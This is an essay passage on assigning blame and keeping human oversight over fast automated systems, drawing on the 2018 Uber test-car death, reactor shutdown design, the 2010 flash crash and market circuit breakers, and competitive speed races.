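The death of Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, shows how hard it can be to divide the blame. On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car killed her as she pushed her bicycle across a road. US investigators found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but that the software did not predict her path correctly. Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

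Vasquez had been looking at her phone, and the investigators thought an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe, so she bore some responsibility. But Uber had assigned one person to monitor a system that seldom required intervention, a task people do badly, and the investigators also criticised how the company supervised its drivers.

The chemical industry's rules for when a safety calculation can count an operator's response as protection suggest a fairer way to assign blame. If the calculation does not count her response, nobody should blame her after an accident for failing to provide that protection. Responsibility then falls on the people who chose the machine, set its limits and approved it.

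### Should people refuse machines they cannot interrupt?

People who argue for trust in advance assume that somebody will run the fast process. A critic can object that people should not switch on a machine that nobody can interrupt, or should slow the process until somebody can. On this view, careful approval may even do harm by making a reckless project look responsible.

The objection is weak where the danger exists without the machine. Without an automatic recovery system, an F-16 whose pilot has passed out will still hit the ground in seconds. Physics also set the speed of the voltage rise that blacked out Spain and Portugal, and a law requiring human approval could not have slowed it. People can make such emergencies rarer by flying higher or running a grid with wider margins, but once one begins, only a machine can respond in time.

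It is much stronger for the reactor. Physics determines how fast the mixture heats after the cooling fails, but the owner chose a mixture concentrated enough to heat that quickly. If a more dilute mixture would give operators 15 minutes, the owner needs a good reason not to use it. The reason might be cost or another danger, since a slower process may need a larger vessel with more material in it. The approver should ask for this comparison before evaluating the shutdown system.

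In other cases people are in a hurry mainly because their competitors are. A share trader who responds later than her rivals loses money, although nothing about shares themselves requires a response within a thousandth of a second. This competition for speed produced the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. According to the joint report by the two US market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, a large investor started a program at 2:32 p.m. to sell futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The program set its pace by trading volume, regardless of price. High-speed traders bought contracts and quickly resold them, often to each other, which raised the volume and so made the program sell faster.

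The price of the contracts fell by more than 5 percent in under five minutes, though some researchers dispute how much the selling program contributed. At 2:45:28 p.m. the exchange's own software detected that further orders could push the price down sharply and paused trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then began to recover. Shares on other exchanges had no such pause, and between 2:40 and 3 p.m. more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60 percent away from their earlier values. Exchanges later cancelled those trades.

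The five-second pause was too short for people to work out what had happened. It mainly let buyers return and stopped the programs from reacting to one another. The pause was automatic, and the exchange had to choose its limits in advance. US regulators later introduced pauses that do give people time to think, lasting five minutes for single shares and 15 minutes for the whole market when a main index falls by 7 or 13 percent.

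Delays can also backfire. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that halted stock trading for 15 minutes after a 5 percent fall and closed the markets for the day after a 7 percent fall. The markets hit both limits on two of the first four trading days, and regulators suspended the rule. Many observers think investors rushed to sell before the next halt could trap them.

A single company can rarely slow such a race. Suppose two traders each earn 10 if both check their programs carefully and 7 if neither does. If only one checks, she earns 5 and her rival earns 12. Each earns more by skipping the checks whatever the other does, so both end up with 7. If the exchange imposes the same delay on both, neither loses by being careful and each can earn 10. The critic's demand is therefore most practical when one authority can impose the delay on every competitor.

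To find out whether competition is the reason machines must act so fast, a regulator can ask what would happen if every machine in the field waited ten seconds. On a share market, the public would lose very little. In the fast reactor, the wait would use up most of the time available to save the vessel. Rival armed forces might also be better off if all their weapons waited for a person's approval, but they have no equivalent of a stock exchange to impose the wait. They would need an agreement and a way to check that each side was keeping it.
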